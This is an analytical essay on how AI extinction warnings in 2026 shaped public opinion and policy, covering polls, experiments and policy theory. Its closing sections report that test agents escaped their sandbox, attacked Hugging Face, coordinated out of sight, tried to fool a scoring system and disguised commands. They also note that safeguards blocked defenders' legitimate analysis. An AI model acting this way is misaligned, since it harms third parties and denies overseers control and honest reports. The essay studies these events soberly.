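By autumn 2026, opinion on AI extinction seemed not to have fully divided along party lines. A Pentagon official in a Republican administration was hostile to Coxon's warning, and Jacobin, a socialist magazine, was hostile to extinction warnings in general. The alliances are also confusing. Bareis and colleagues argue that ties between the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped bring existential risk to the centre of US policy, yet they also call Andreessen an accelerationist,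 someone who wants AI to develop faster. These reactions don't follow a simple party line, but a few prominent examples can't show how far voters have divided by party.

### The marketing argument

Many critics reject extinction warnings as advertising. According to Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), a technology powerful enough to destroy everyone also looks worth a massive share of society's resources. Marx says such stories impress investors, and Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the threat a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". The argument has four steps:

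1. AI companies profit if people believe AI is powerful.
2. Extinction warnings make AI seem powerful.
3. So the warnings are sales talk.
4. So they deserve no belief.

When Coxon posted his warning, both OpenAI and Anthropic were looking towards stock-market listings that might value them at a trillion dollars. According to a column in the Indian newspaper Mint, AI has not yet produced many immediate returns for investors, which gives companies a reason to talk about what it may do later.

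The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* describes two cases in which AI companies called their own models dangerous. In 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2 as too dangerous to release, then released it anyway, and the main result was more curiosity about the company. In April 2026 Anthropic said its Mythos model was too good at finding software flaws for general release, and gave access only to selected companies. The column also cites research, going back to the 1940s, in which speakers were more persuasive when they admitted weaknesses in their case. On this view, a company that admits to a danger looks honest as well as powerful. Mint's columnist thinks it also looks like the best guardian against the danger, and compares this to letting arsonists be firefighters.

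These examples support the second step better for hacking than for extinction. Customers will pay for a model that can find software flaws because they want to fix them. It is much less clear that they will pay more for a product because a later version might escape its makers' control. Smith compares the pitch to a salesman offering a microwave that might wipe out the human race. Investors may react differently from customers, but none of these writers tested that. An experiment could show investors the same company description with or without an extinction warning and compare how much they would pay for its shares. The rise in AI companies' value since 2023 isn't enough to show that the warnings attract investors, because AI systems also improved during those years.

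The argument is most convincing when it doesn't accuse anyone of lying. Serazio says the warnings are part of the sell "intentional or not", and the unplanned selection Koopmans describes could make them so. If reporters, investors and company publicists mostly pass on the worries that make the technology sound momentous, the public will hear a selection of warnings that suits the industry, even if every speaker is sincere. Proof that Coxon was sincere would therefore not refute this version of the argument.

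The first of three main replies to the claim that warnings are marketing is that they invite restrictions that would hurt the companies. Big Technology observes that American politicians responded to Anthropic researchers' warnings with calls for hearings and pauses, just when the companies needed fast growth to justify their valuations. It concludes that if this was a marketing campaign, it was "a massive failure". This reply is strong against the idea that competent executives planned the warnings. It is weaker if those executives expect governments to discuss restrictions but never impose them, or if the speaker is an employee whose message the company didn't choose.

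A second reply is that people outside the companies say the same thing. Bengio built his career at a university. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote after Coxon's post that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk. Yudkowsky wants AI development shut down, which is hard to explain as marketing. Academics and campaigners have interests too, such as grants and fame, but these don't depend on the price of Anthropic's shares. The basic worry is also decades older than these companies, so Ball can hardly be right that the industry imposed it, although the industry may well have made it famous.

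Finally, a speaker's motive doesn't determine whether a statement is true. A company that sells smoke alarms profits when people fear house fires, but house fires do kill people. Serazio accepts this, writing that the risks and the rewards can both be real. The fourth step of the argument therefore doesn't follow from the third, even if the first three steps are correct.

### Rules that shut out rivals

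In another version of the argument, large AI companies spread fear to influence regulators rather than investors and get rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control.

Safety rules can burden small companies more than large ones. If every developer has to spend $10 million a year on safety tests, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.1% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million spends half. A licence requirement could also put small companies at a disadvantage, and a ban on publishing powerful models could eliminate competitors who give theirs away. Mint's columnist is suspicious that several industry leaders asked governments to restrict them, since businesses seldom do. Being seen as responsible guardians would also help the largest companies, because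 officials writing the rules might ask them for advice.

The reply about costly restrictions doesn't necessarily refute this variant, since a company might welcome a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more. But if the variant is right, large companies should support the rules proposed by people who fear extinction. California's bill SB 1047 is evidence against this. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence warning of 2023, helped draft the bill, which would have required safety tests and made large companies legally liable. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

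One bill isn't enough to refute the general suspicion. A company can ask for regulation in principle while opposing bills that would hurt it and supporting bills that would protect it. Whether a rule shuts out rivals depends mostly on its details, such as whether small developers are exempt. Coxon's temporary ban on improving models would probably help rivals, because if it applied only to the most capable systems, companies behind the leaders could use the time to catch up. So the variant is a good reason to read proposed rules closely and ask whom they would burden, but it has very little bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

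### How much to discount an interested speaker

A speaker's interest should still affect how much we believe her, and probability theory can show roughly how much. We divide the probability that she would give the warning if the danger were serious by the probability that she would give it if it weren't. We then multiply our original odds that the danger is serious by this likelihood ratio to get our new odds.

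Suppose a listener initially gives a serious danger a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9. The figures in this table are invented to show the method.

| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is serious | Chance of warning if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Listener's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no interest either way | 80% | 20% | 4 | 31% |
| Gains from warning | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
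| Would warn whatever the facts | 90% | 90% | 1 | 10% |
| Loses by warning | 40% | 5% | 8 | 47% |

Even a speaker who would warn whatever the facts leaves the listener's estimate of the danger at 10%, where it began, because a worthless warning is no reason to lower it. The marketing argument can be right that such a speaker's warnings "deserve no belief" if that means we should ignore them, but it is wrong about every speaker in the table if it means we should conclude that AI is safe.

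Agreement between speakers adds evidence only if they are independent. Two speakers of the first kind who reached their views separately would raise the listener's probability to 64%, but if the second just repeated the first, it would stay at 31%. Colleagues at one AI company read the same internal reports and talk to one another, so agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent speakers.

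Chief executives probably belong nearest the second row, although they could also lose from regulation. Smith reports that Altman once put the risk of extinction at about 2%, while Amodei has repeatedly given 25% for an outcome in which things go "really, really badly". These outcomes aren't quite the same. Both men run companies that profit if AI seems powerful, so that interest can't explain why their figures differ so much. Anthropic's reputation for caution might explain part of the gap, and so might an honest disagreement. A researcher who resigns is closer to the first row, or to the fourth if she gives up a lot of money and has no new career lined up.

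Self-interest is a reason to discount reassurances as well as warnings. An executive who says his company's product is safe has an obvious interest in saying so, and an official who wants the military to adopt AI quickly may have one too. Someone who discounts only the warnings will end up too confident that nothing is wrong.

A speaker's vested interest matters much less when outsiders can check the claim. Mint reports that two independent committees, as well as an internal one, investigated the attack on Hugging Face, so the public doesn't have to rely on OpenAI's account of what its agents did. Nobody can check a personal risk estimate of 10% or 25% in this way. A listener who distrusts AI companies should therefore discount their employees' estimates heavily, but has much less reason to discount a description of an incident that independent investigators have confirmed.

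## What warnings do to public opinion

*Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports on a Politico poll from 13–15 September 2026, the week after Coxon's post. In the poll, 26% of American respondents thought AI leaders warned of human extinction to make their products look more powerful or important, and about half thought the leaders meant what they said. People who find a speaker sincere may still think she is wrong, and those who agree with her may not act on it.

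### Hearing, believing, ranking and acting

Pollsters can ask whether people have heard a warning, whether they believe it, how high they rank the danger among other problems, and whether they have acted on it. A high number on one question doesn't imply a high number on the next.

September's warnings reached most Americans in some form. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. In that poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The true share may be lower, since some people don't like to admit they missed a big story. The question was about a slowdown, not extinction.

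In an early October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% of registered US voters said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.

Extinction draws much less concern when people judge it alongside other dangers. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll on several risks from the growth of AI.

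| Risk | Share who called it a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

People worry more about how other people will use AI than about what AI will do by itself. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same order.

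In Chapman University's spring 2026 survey of Americans' fears, AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*. Corrupt government officials ranked first, as they do every year.

Acting is the hardest of the four to measure, because polls mostly record whether people want somebody else to act. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. People can give that answer without ever writing to a legislator or changing their vote.

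### How one poll found 73% and another 33%

In Quinnipiac's headline figure, 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival. Two weeks later, ABC and its partners found that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Opinion is very unlikely to have changed that much in that time, so most of the difference must come from the questions.

| Pollster and date | Sample | What respondents judged | Result | Source |
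|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate | The Express Tribune |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry that they will | CBS News |
| Quinnipiac, 30 September (release date) | US adults | Whether future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll |
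| Reuters/Ipsos, six days to 5 October | Registered voters | Whether AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | 62% said it could | CNA |
| AP-NORC, 8 October (release date) | US adults | The pace of AI development | 64% said too fast | Fortune |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 adults | The risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% said high risk | The Pulse of NH |

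The first difference is which answers each figure counts. Quinnipiac's 73% combines people who were very concerned with those who were somewhat concerned, while ABC's 33% includes only those who called the risk high. If we count only the strong answers, treating "almost certain" and "significant" as strong in Politico's poll, the three results are 38%, 37% and 33%. This removes most of the 40-point gap, although the match is partly luck because "very concerned" and "high risk" don't mean the same thing.

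Being concerned about a risk is also different from thinking it likely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might not call the risk high but could still reasonably be very concerned, because the harm would be so great. And the Quinnipiac wording is easy to agree with, because a future system that "could potentially threaten" human survival might never do so, and the question sets no date.

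Finally, ABC's respondents rated extinction alongside hacking and lost jobs. A person who has just called hacking a high risk may give a lower rating to something that seems less likely. So 73% is a fair estimate of how many Americans are at least somewhat worried about AI and human survival, and 33% is a better estimate of how many consider extinction a serious prospect.

We should be cautious even about the strong answers, such as Politico's 17%. Taken literally, that figure would mean that one American adult in six is almost certain AI will destroy humanity. If they really believed that, they would presumably talk about it much more than they do. Some respondents probably choose the most extreme option to express dislike of AI or the companies that make it.

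Far fewer people mention AI as an extinction risk when they have to think of it themselves. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such risks, asked Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction in the next century. In December 2022, soon after the release of ChatGPT, 6.9% mentioned AI, and in April 2023 12.3% did. That is an increase of 78%, not the 178% the organisation reports, and the April figure represents only about 43 of 350 people. Still, most people don't name AI unprompted, even if a majority will agree that the danger exists when a pollster describes it.

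The wording of the question also affects how divided the parties look. In Politico's poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. On ABC's stricter question, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk. Concern is therefore more common among Democrats, but supporters of both parties disagree among themselves.

### Whether opinion moved in September

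The most direct test of whether the warnings changed minds is to compare answers to the same question before and after them, and Reuters/Ipsos provides the best comparison on the question of human survival. In October 2026, 62% of voters said AI could risk the future of humankind, roughly the same share as in August 2025, according to CNA. Coxon's thread, the Hugging Face breach and the industry's calls for a slowdown all came between the two polls.

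*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI in surveys from 2023 and 2025. The surveys covered different countries and used different questions, so this is only a rough indication that concern has been stable.

More general attitudes moved a little or not at all. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. In a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 percentage points, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll*. If the August poll was about the same size, the margin of error for the change is √(3² + 3²), or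 about 4 points, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

Americans were already turning against AI before September. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes towards it worsened this year, especially among young adults, after improving for two years. Chapman's spring survey was the first in which fears about AI reached the top ten, and in May most people told CBS News (2026) that they expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

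A post with about 170 million views had surprisingly little visible effect on public opinion. One explanation is that most people already thought what it said was possible. If so, that existing belief may have helped the warning spread, as frame resonance would predict.

Polls 14 months apart would also miss a jump in concern that faded within weeks, or a fall in early 2026 that reversed in September. They would not show a change in intensity either, because a voter who went from thinking extinction barely possible to thinking it likely would give the same answer both times. President Trump, who called the warnings a "hoax", may have persuaded some people to stop worrying while Coxon persuaded others to start. Polls asking ABC's question in August and again in late September could have detected some of these changes.

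### What happens when people read a warning

Experiments can isolate the effect of a warning better than polls can, because the researcher decides who sees it. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory ran seven surveys, each with 50 American participants. The participants answered the same questions about extinction before and after reading or watching one news item about the danger from AI.

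Nearly every measure rose. After an article in *The Economist*, 52% of participants showed more awareness of AI in their lists of possible causes of extinction. The figure was 48% for items from CNN, CNBC and *Time*, and around 30% for an article and a video from Fox News. Participants' average estimate of the probability of extinction rose by 11 percentage points after Yudkowsky's article in *Time* and by about 4 after another *Time* article. The average increase in concern, on a scale from 0 to 10, ranged from 0.7 for the Fox video to 1.5 for CNN and *The Economist*.

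These effects are large, but the study's design exaggerates them. It had no control group of people who answered the questions twice without seeing a warning. Someone who has just read about extinction from AI and is then asked to list causes of extinction will probably include AI because it is fresh in her memory. She can also guess what the researchers hope to find.

The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that trusted outlets are more persuasive, since more than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time*, compared with about 58% for Fox. But the outlets ran different items with different speakers. Each survey also had only 50 people, so the difference between 52% and 48% is two people. A fair test would show everyone the same article and change only the outlet named.

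In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used a stronger design, running three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. They publicly registered their hypotheses before each experiment, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards.

| Study | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February 2024 | 3,000 in the US |
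| 2 | 21 May 2024 | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK |
| 3 | 13 June 2024 | 4,800 in the US |

One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential risks from AI. Another read five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a fourth saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

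The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. That is about 6 or 7% of the scale's range. When participants in Study 3 answered on a scale from 1 to 10, the increase was 0.31 and could have been due to chance. These effects are smaller than the ones from 2023, probably partly because of the missing control group. A whole article should also persuade more than five headlines.

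In both projects, people answered within minutes of seeing the warning, and neither project surveyed them again a month later. The Existential Risk Observatory itself calls for research that follows people over time. If the effect of one article fades in a few days, every experiment could find that warnings shift opinion even while national polls stay flat for years.

### Which warnings people would act on

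Some campaigners think it is a mistake to raise extinction with the public. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for a campaign agency and two organisations concerned with AI, argue that warnings about jobs and children would mobilise more people. They tested this with 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, using 18 short messages on six themes.

The survey used maximum difference scaling. Respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, based on how likely each message was to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They did this 15 times with different sets. Because they had to choose, they couldn't rate every message highly.

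On average, messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction were in the middle, and messages about extinction came last. Extinction ranked last or second to last for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract says it was weakest "across all demographics".

A message can come last and still persuade people, because respondents had to call one of the four messages on the screen the least compelling even if all four would persuade them to sign a petition. Three messages are also few to represent a theme. One odd line about AI as a therapist pulled down the average for mental health, and a badly written message could have done the same for extinction. The test also didn't record whether anyone signed a petition. In the same project's focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but seldom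 connected the subject with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Jobs, the theme that won the test, may therefore produce less political action than its score suggests.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction warnings fail: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they have no personal experience to connect with the danger. All three are plausible, but the evidence comes from other subjects, such as cancer care and advertising. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested them directly in the case of AI.

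Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low from 2021 to 2025, peaking when the Center for AI Safety published its statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when they rose along with news about a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. News about one identifiable victim seems to have led more people to look up regulation than any of the open letters had.

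All of this evidence predates the incidents of 2026. The test also couldn't reproduce what made Coxon's warning news, such as the fact that it came from an insider who had just resigned. The test is worth repeating now, with some messages attributed to a former employee and a count of how many people actually contact a representative.

### The distraction argument

If people respond more to present harms, extinction warnings might do damage by drawing attention away from them. The journal *Nature* took this view in a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes as urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* attributes a similar position to the British House of Lords, which said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The argument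 can be set out like this:

1. The public, the news and governments can pay attention to only a limited number of problems.
2. Extinction warnings take some of this attention.
3. They take it from the harms AI is already causing.
4. So those harms get less attention than they otherwise would, and people neglect them.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, that public arenas have a limited carrying capacity. The second is true of any warning that people notice. The argument depends on the third, which doesn't follow from the other two. Time spent reading about extinction could come from time spent on football or tax policy rather than from other AI problems. A frightening story about AI might also make readers curious about the whole subject, including bias and fraud. The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats this as the normal case.

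Hoes and Gilardi tested whether extinction headlines reduce people's concern about immediate harms. The table shows the change in ratings of immediate risks among respondents who read these headlines, compared with those who read none. The last column gives the P value, where a low number means chance is an unlikely explanation. The researchers adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses.

| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
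|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happened | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happened | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

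Negative numbers in the table would indicate distraction, but six of the seven are positive. The exception is the largest change in the table, and its p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they occurred, perhaps because bias looks minor beside the end of humanity. When the researchers asked again with more participants in Study 3, the effect disappeared, so it was probably chance. The only clearly significant result suggests the opposite of distraction, but it also shrank when the researchers repeated the experiment.

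Respondents in every group thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. This fits the American polls of 2026, in which hacking and lost jobs ranked far above extinction.

The experiments are good evidence that a few extinction headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms. They are weaker evidence against the argument as a whole, partly because respondents could rate both extinction and bias a 9, so the ratings didn't test the first premise, that attention is limited. Dividing $10 between charities after reading the headlines would have forced respondents to make a trade-off. The headlines also had only a small effect on beliefs about extinction, so any side effect on other beliefs would probably be even smaller and hard to detect. By 2024, most participants must have already come across extinction warnings, including those in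 the group that saw no headlines.

Hoes states the finding more cautiously than the paper's title does. In a University of Zurich press release, she says that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

### Attention in the news, in budgets and on agendas

Critics who call extinction warnings a distraction usually worry that the warnings divert newspapers, funders and governments from other problems. Readers' concern is a poor guide to whether this happens, because an editor with room for only one of two stories has to choose between them even if her readers care about both.

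The evidence from these arenas is patchy, but most of it doesn't support the argument. Societal harms got far more news coverage than existential risk between 2022 and 2024, though they might have had an even larger share without the warnings.

Search data suggest that interest in AI's present harms and interest in extinction can rise together. When searches about AI and suicide jumped in August 2025, searches for "AI extinction" rose too, and Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the second rise to the first. If they are right, a present harm drew some attention to extinction. It would be useful to know whether extinction warnings also affect attention to present harms, for example whether newspapers printed more or fewer stories about biased software in the weeks after the Center for AI Safety's statement.

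Funding didn't collapse either, at least at first. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's DAIR Institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, after that spring's famous extinction warnings. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three, about four times as much per year. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so these figures can rule out only a sudden collapse. The surge of interest in AI after ChatGPT may also have raised funding for every kind of AI work.

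The clearest support for the distraction argument comes from the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction and one with harms to democracy, rights and fairness. That same week, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs along with dangers from the most powerful systems. The order could be as long as its drafters wanted, but the two-day summit had time for only a limited number of sessions. Distraction is therefore most likely when limited room forces someone to leave topics out.

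## How warnings reach policy

Legislatures and agencies, like the British summit, are short of time. Members of the US Congress typically introduce more than 10,000 bills in a two-year term and pass a few hundred. A bill needs a committee willing to hear it, time for a vote in each chamber and staff who understand it. If it requires inspections, it also needs money for inspectors every year. Public attention can make officials more willing to spend this time and money, but legislators who publicly agree with a warning may still spend the whole session on other matters, such as the budget.

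Policy tends to stay much the same for years and then change suddenly. Baumgartner and Jones explain this pattern in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*. Usually, pressure from one side provokes pressure from the other, and policy barely moves. Occasionally, one change makes the next more likely, as when politicians talk about a problem, voters worry more, and politicians then talk about it more. A warning can persuade many people and still have no effect on the law if it also alarms those who would lose from a new rule.

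### Problems, proposals and politics

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon studied how subjects get onto a government's agenda, drawing on 247 interviews with people involved in American health and transport policy. He described three streams that run mostly independently. The first is problems, which officials notice through statistics, complaints about existing programmes or dramatic events. The second is proposals, which civil servants, legislative staff and academics draft and revise for years, often before anyone has a use for them. The third is politics, meaning the public mood, elections and the strength of organised groups.

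A major change is most likely when a recognized problem, an available proposal and favorable politics come together, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. These windows usually close quickly, so it helps to have a proposal ready. Some people wait years with one, then attach it to whichever problem comes up.

Public warnings mostly affect the first stream, and sometimes the public mood. They seldom include anything a committee could vote on. Someone drafting Coxon's temporary ban, for instance, would have to decide which models it covered, who would check compliance and when it would end.

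Kingdon's interviews also give some reason to doubt that publicity matters most. Only about a quarter of the people he spoke to treated the mass media as important, while far more mentioned interest groups or researchers. He thought reporters mostly covered what officials were already doing. But the interviews date from the late 1970s, and officials may not notice or want to admit how much the news affects them.

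### A famous bill that failed

California's SB 1047 addressed a problem with a detailed proposal, but it failed for political reasons. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. Its testing and liability rules would have applied to developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train, and those developers would also have needed the ability to shut the models down.

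California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, attracted unusual attention for a state bill. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported it, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi opposed it. Both chambers passed it comfortably, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how they were used, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

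The bill's visibility did little to help once a single official could reject it. Visibility may even have hurt the bill's chances, since a less famous bill might have provoked less opposition, though nobody can test that.

Wiener returned with SB 53, a milder bill that required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, so it would have been premature to call the campaign a failure at the end of 2024.

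### Access without publicity

Koopmans's claim that activists interact with officials mainly through the mass media is much less true of people who can get a meeting. On 24 May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, and the government's account of the meeting listed existential threats among the risks discussed. Six days later, the Center for AI Safety's statement brought the three executives' worries worldwide news coverage.

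Funders can also pay for expertise inside government. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, was funding fellows who worked on technology in congressional offices and federal agencies. A fellow can suggest wording for a bill without needing a public audience.

Direct access is especially useful for stopping a law. As NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* points out, a federal bill has to pass the House and the Senate and avoid a presidential veto, so its opponents need to stop it at only one of these stages. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block one.

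The two routes overlap, because officials who have just read about a warning are more likely to ask an adviser about it. The difference still matters when measuring what public warnings achieve, because a famous warning may get the credit for a law that advisers had been working on quietly for years. Access to policymakers is also unequal. A chief executive can get a meeting with a prime minister, but someone whom a hiring program rejected unfairly probably can't, and may need publicity much more.

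### The break-in at Hugging Face

In summer 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI (2026) says it had reduced the models' usual refusals and switched off other safeguards to see everything they could do. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, where they could do little more than install software packages through an internal server. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server, used it to reach the internet, and inferred that Hugging Face, where developers share models and data, might hold solutions to the test.

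Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes the attack from the victim's side. A malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's machines. The intruder then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events and concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the entire attack. The intruder reached some internal datasets, but the company found no tampering with its public models. It reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose AI was responsible.

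Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the breach on 20 July as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. That day, OpenAI concluded internally that its own agents were probably responsible. It said so publicly on 21 July, which linked the breach to a well-known company. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reported this to an international audience the next day, along with Altman's admission of "a significant security incident".

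The public learned much more on 26 August, when OpenAI published a technical report and two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent one. About 700 agents were involved, whereas earlier reports had described a single rogue agent, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in 700-strong swarm, tried to cover tracks*. The 700 belonged to a group of roughly 1,200 that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

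The investigators also disagreed with OpenAI's initial statement that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*, METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scoring system worked so that they could fool it. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had also successfully disguised commands as different ones, though METR called this small-scale.

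OpenAI could have acted earlier. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that its models had reached the web by 26 May and that an internal team noticed. On 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face, agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure in two separate incidents.

The independent report is good evidence of how the agents behaved, but it isn't enough to judge how well OpenAI responded. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* says OpenAI dictated the terms, limited the inquiry to one week of the agents' activity and let three researchers into its offices for only a few days. METR took no payment for the work. It has called for independent researchers to investigate the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months.

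### Whether it was a focusing event

Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studied oil spills, earthquakes, hurricanes and nuclear accidents, defined a focusing event in *After Disaster* (1997) as a sudden, relatively uncommon event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm. The harm falls on a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time. That timing gives officials and powerful groups no head start in deciding how to present the event, so outsiders have a better chance of being heard.

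The break-in was uncommon as far as anyone knew, but it became less so when Anthropic and Meta reported breaches by their own agents. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee that later examined the break-in, worried that many incidents might never become public. Most of the harm was to one company, although OpenAI later found that its agents had used accounts on four other services.

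That harm was modest, so the event counts mainly as a sign of something worse, and it could support a demand for more safety restrictions or for fewer. Many took it as proof that AI could escape human control. David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, drew a different lesson before OpenAI's role was widely known. According to ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate* (2026), he argued that safety restrictions were putting American models at a disadvantage. Hugging Face had first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards couldn't tell a defender from an attacker and blocked the work, so it turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model.

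The other two conditions fit less well. The attack took a weekend, but agents had been getting out of their testing environments since May. The public and most officials learned each fact at the same time, first that Hugging Face had been a victim, then that OpenAI was responsible, then how many agents had taken part. But OpenAI had known about the first escapes for almost two months before the disclosure, and it decided how much to publish and when. Birkland's last condition is meant to exclude this kind of head start.

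On balance, the break-in seems close enough to count as a focusing event. It was an unusual one because, unlike an earthquake, it became public in instalments, each of which gave reporters a new story.

Birkland found that focusing events had more effect on policy where organised groups were ready to use them. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for well over a decade before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. Hurricanes killed people and destroyed towns but produced no comparable campaign, because few groups outside government were organised around them.

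AI had such groups in July 2026. Within two weeks of the first disclosure, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) called on Congress to investigate. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and named the incident as an example. They had probably been working on the bill before OpenAI's announcement two days earlier, since two days is very little time to write a bill and find a co-sponsor from the other party. That would fit Kingdon's account, in which people develop proposals before there is a problem to attach them to.

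### The Senate investigates

The clearest link between extinction warnings and an official act is a letter that Republican senator Josh Hawley sent to Altman on 9 September. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) notes that Hawley used recent warnings about existential risk to strengthen his case. He asked 16 detailed questions about the break-in and set a deadline of 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal wrote separately.

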